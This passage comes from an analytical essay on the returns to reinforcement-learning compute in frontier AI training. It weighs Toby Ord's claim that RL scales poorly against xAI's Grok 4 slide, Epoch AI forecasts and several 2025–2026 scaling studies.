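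Grok 4's gain on ARC-AGI-2 over Grok 3, which ARC Prize had listed at 0.0%, may not come entirely from more RL compute. Grok 3 cost $0.14 per task in that test, and Grok 4 cost $2 to $4, as reported in The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. Much of that difference probably reflects longer reasoning. xAI had also taught Grok 4 to use tools, collected checkable tasks from many new fields, and made training more efficient. Any of these could have raised the scores without more RL compute.

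A curve from within a single training run comes closer to isolating the effect of compute. xAI plotted one for the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam and described the gains as smooth. That suggests RL was still raising scores late in the run, but we can't infer from it what Grok 4 would have scored with a tenth of the RL compute.

### Why the next tenfold costs more

Ord argued in October 2025 that the early growth of RL had added very little to total training compute, and that this was about to change. The table shows why by setting pretraining compute at 1 and multiplying RL compute by ten from different starting points.

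| RL compared with pretraining | Total before | Total after ten times more RL | Increase in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 20% | 1.2 | 3 | 2.5 times |
| 33% | 1.33 | 4.33 | 3.25 times |
| 100% (parity) | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |

Beyond the last row, RL makes up nearly all of the total, and each further tenfold increase costs almost ten times as much.

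A lab might still spend that much if the returns were good. Ord's evidence that they are poor comes mainly from a chart that OpenAI published with o1. Its two panels show accuracy on AIME problems as RL compute and inference compute each grow about a hundredfold. More RL raised o1's accuracy from roughly 33% to 66%, while more inference compute raised it from roughly 20% to 80%. The RL line is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take four tenfold increases in RL compute, compared with two in inference compute. Ord's rule of thumb is therefore that 10,000 times more RL gives the same improvement as 100 times more inference compute. A longer curve from the o3 launch fits the rule reasonably well, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases.

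Ord then estimates how much more RL compute it would take to match the gain from one generation of GPT models to the next. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Earlier estimates by Jones (2021) and Epoch AI suggest that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times more inference compute, which is three tenfold steps. If RL needs twice as many steps as inference, it needs six, or a millionfold increase. For Grok 4, Ord calculates that xAI would have to replace every GPU in Colossus with five data centres the size of Colossus, and use five years of the world's electricity to run them.

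The estimate of one million depends heavily on how steep the lines are. Taken at face value, the o1 figures imply that RL needs 1.8 times as many steps as inference, which would lower it to about 300,000. At 1.5 times as many, it would be about 30,000.

### How much depends on the slide?

xAI's slide was Ord's only direct evidence that a lab had reached parity. As estimated above, Grok 4's RL may have matched pretraining in GPU-hours while using only a fifth to a third as many FLOP. In that case another tenfold increase would multiply the FLOP by 2.5 to 3.25, but the cost by 5.5, because cost follows GPU-hours. Parity in GPU-hours is all Ord's argument needs.

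If RL took only a fifth of pretraining's GPU-hours, the next tenfold increase in RL would multiply total training compute by 2.5. xAI could have increased RL fivefold before reaching parity. At the pace Epoch AI has cited, tenfold every four months, RL compute grows fivefold in less than three months. Even at tenfold a year, that takes only about eight months.

The slide matters even less for the millionfold increase, because the required growth in total compute is infeasible either way. Starting from parity, a million times more RL compute would multiply total compute by 500,000 (Ord rounds this to a million). If RL started at a fifth of pretraining compute, it would multiply the total by about 170,000.

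In September 2025, Epoch AI made a related forecast that does not depend on the slide. It expected that post-training compute could not keep growing at its current rate for much more than a year, because tripling it would soon mean nearly tripling the whole training budget. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it grows a thousandfold in a year. A lab that began the year with RL compute at 1% of pretraining compute would end it with ten times as much RL compute as pretraining compute, and its total training compute would have grown about 11-fold. The largest training runs had been growing only about fivefold a year.

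Epoch did not take this to mean progress would stall. It thought labs would go back to increasing total training compute as new data centres opened, and that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5 had. It also warned that a shortage of text for pretraining or tasks for RL could be an obstacle.

### Are the returns really so poor?

Charts from one company, OpenAI, are weak evidence for a general law. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that Ord read slopes off only a few points, on charts with unlabelled compute axes. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the cost, so later methods may well be more efficient.

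Ord's comparisons between finished models are weaker still. OpenAI may have changed much besides RL compute between o1 and o3. For GPT-5, Ord infers the amount of RL from his own rule, so GPT-5 can't be evidence for that rule.

The best public experiments are those of Khatri and colleagues, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on training a model with 8 billion weights to solve mathematics problems. They measured its accuracy on 1,000 problems that they had held back, and found that an S-shaped curve fitted the results:

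accuracy = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the accuracy at the start, A is the ceiling, and C is the compute spent so far. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In one set of runs, B was about 2 for the best recipe. At that value, the model makes about 10% of its total gain by a third of C_mid and 90% by three times C_mid. This ninefold increase in compute therefore yields about 80% of the gain, and any compute beyond it can add only the last 10%.

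But Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling by changing the recipe. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61% in one comparison. Longer rollouts (up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model surpassed the small one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Other choices, such as how rewards were scaled, mostly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling.

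OpenAI's curves rise over a far wider range than ninefold, perhaps because OpenAI had many more problems to train on or a training method that plateaus at a higher level. If so, a lab's returns from RL depend as much on its methods and its supply of problems as on its chips.

Khatri and colleagues' curves also predicted later results well. In their largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours matched the results up to 100,000. But that is only a doubling of compute, and Grok 4's RL would have been about 2,000 times larger than that run if it matched pretraining in GPU-hours.

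*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found no ceiling on the gains from more reinforcement learning compute within the range it tested. The researchers trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. Each tenfold increase in compute removed roughly the same percentage of a model's remaining errors. Larger models learned more from the same compute, but this advantage grew little beyond 32 billion weights.

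Tan and colleagues' results on data are encouraging for a lab that is short of problems. For a fixed amount of training, their models did about as well when they saw each problem 25 times as when every problem was new, though they began to overfit at 100 repeats. But training on mathematics raised scores on programming and science only marginally, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. The researchers tested no models above 72 billion weights and used RL only on mathematics, so their findings may not carry over to a model like Grok 4.

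Early in training, gains that will plateau can look the same as gains that will continue steadily. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both kinds of curve to the first 200 steps of two runs and could barely tell the curves apart. They then continued to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the steady curve, while the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no scaling laws exist for arbitrary RL tasks. Since nearly doubling the compute can separate the two curves, a forecast over a factor of a million deserves little trust.

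Ord's 5.5 also assumes that a lab holds pretraining constant. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how best to divide compute between pretraining and RL, using small models pretrained on human chess games and then trained with RL on chess puzzles. According to their fitted curves, the best share for RL rose with the compute budget, from about 20% of total FLOP for a model with 50 million weights to 28% for one with 680 million. More pretraining also made RL improve performance faster, both in chess and in a smaller test with a language model trained on mathematics.

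The estimates above put Grok 4's RL at about 17–25% of its total FLOP, which is close to that range. The split may therefore have been fairly ordinary, even though it looks extreme on xAI's slide. I wouldn't put much weight on the match, since Grok 4 used several hundred thousand times as much compute as the largest budget Shen and colleagues considered. But their results suggest that a lab at parity should expand pretraining and RL together. RL compute could then keep growing as fast as the lab's total compute, but no faster.

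Readers of the essay also objected that RL raises the level of performance at which extra inference compute stops helping, so a model with little RL might never solve some problems, however long it reasons. Ord largely agreed, and conceded that his closing remark about losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence sounded stronger than he intended. But he maintained that most of RL's benefit comes from letting models use longer chains of reasoning, which users pay for with every question.

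But those costs fall quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of capability drops by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score, at roughly a third of the cost.

### The forecasts and 2026

Epoch had estimated that RL's fast growth could last a year. That year had ended by November 2026, and benchmark results showed no slowdown. That month, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, rose above its earlier trend.

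This counts against the view that progress would visibly stagnate soon after parity. Ord told readers he expected progress to slow, but he called this a secondary claim. His main claim was that growth in compute would contribute less to progress than before. He also allowed for one more jump in reasoning from another tenfold increase in RL after GPT-5.

The index can't test that main claim, because it measures model performance, not how much compute developers used for each stage. The gain could have come from a larger pretraining run, as Epoch had predicted for the next generation, or from more RL, better algorithms, or longer reasoning during the test. To separate these effects, a lab would have to publish results for versions of one model that differ only in RL compute, at several fixed limits on tokens per answer.

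### Does half the compute mean half the learning?

In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token it predicts, but in RL on checkable tasks it usually gets one reward for a whole rollout. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an earlier essay by Ord, quantifies this difference. Once pretraining is well under way, each token carries about 3 bits of new information, because the model can already guess much of the text. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most 1 bit, a maximum it reaches only when the model succeeds half the time. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, as in the example at the start, each reward carries about 0.8 bits.

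A rollout of 10,000 tokens therefore provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than pretraining. RL also needs about a third more operations per token, because the model has to generate the text before training on it, so it provides about 40,000 times fewer bits per FLOP. Even if Grok 4's RL had used as many FLOP as its pretraining, it would have supplied at most about 0.0025% as much information. For tasks that take a million tokens, the share would be a hundred times smaller.

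These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. Partial credit can make a reward more informative, and much of what a model learns in pretraining is of little use, like the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) similarly argues that the reward in RL contains few bits, but all of them concern success at the task, and the training method separates them cleanly from the noise in the rollouts. A model that learns from worked examples has to absorb many more bits, only some of which matter.

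Low information per FLOP doesn't explain the shallow slope of OpenAI's RL curve either. One reader of Ord's essay noted that if RL were less efficient by a constant factor, its curve would shift along a logarithmic axis but keep the same slope. The slope would fall only if RL became less efficient as training went on. Rollouts that get longer during training would have that effect, and may account for part of the shallow slope.

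Parity can't settle whether RL now shapes a model's behaviour more than text prediction does, and neither can a count of bits. Choosing between two ways of working, such as guessing an answer or checking it first, takes only one bit, yet it could affect everything the model does. However, the model must already be capable of both, and it gets that ability mostly from pretraining.

Comparisons of models before and after RL suggest that RL mainly changes which existing strategies a model uses. Cheng and colleagues compared 16 answers per question from a model before RL with 16 from after, and found that the average number of distinct strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the post-RL answers used a strategy missing from the 16 pre-RL answers, though a larger pre-RL sample might have included some of those strategies. On easy chess puzzles, Shen and colleagues found that RL mostly reinforced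 good moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it also brought out correct moves that had been very unlikely, and reinforced some wrong ones.

RL could thus dominate how a model approaches the tasks it was trained on, while pretraining still supplies most of what it knows and can do. RL's influence on other tasks is less clear. Ord suspects that RL produces deep but narrow skills, which fits the weak transfer that Tan and colleagues found. Cheng and colleagues found that two models given the same mathematics training often moved in opposite directions on other subjects. xAI's expansion of its RL tasks beyond mathematics and coding may therefore have shaped Grok 4's general behaviour more than the amount of compute did.
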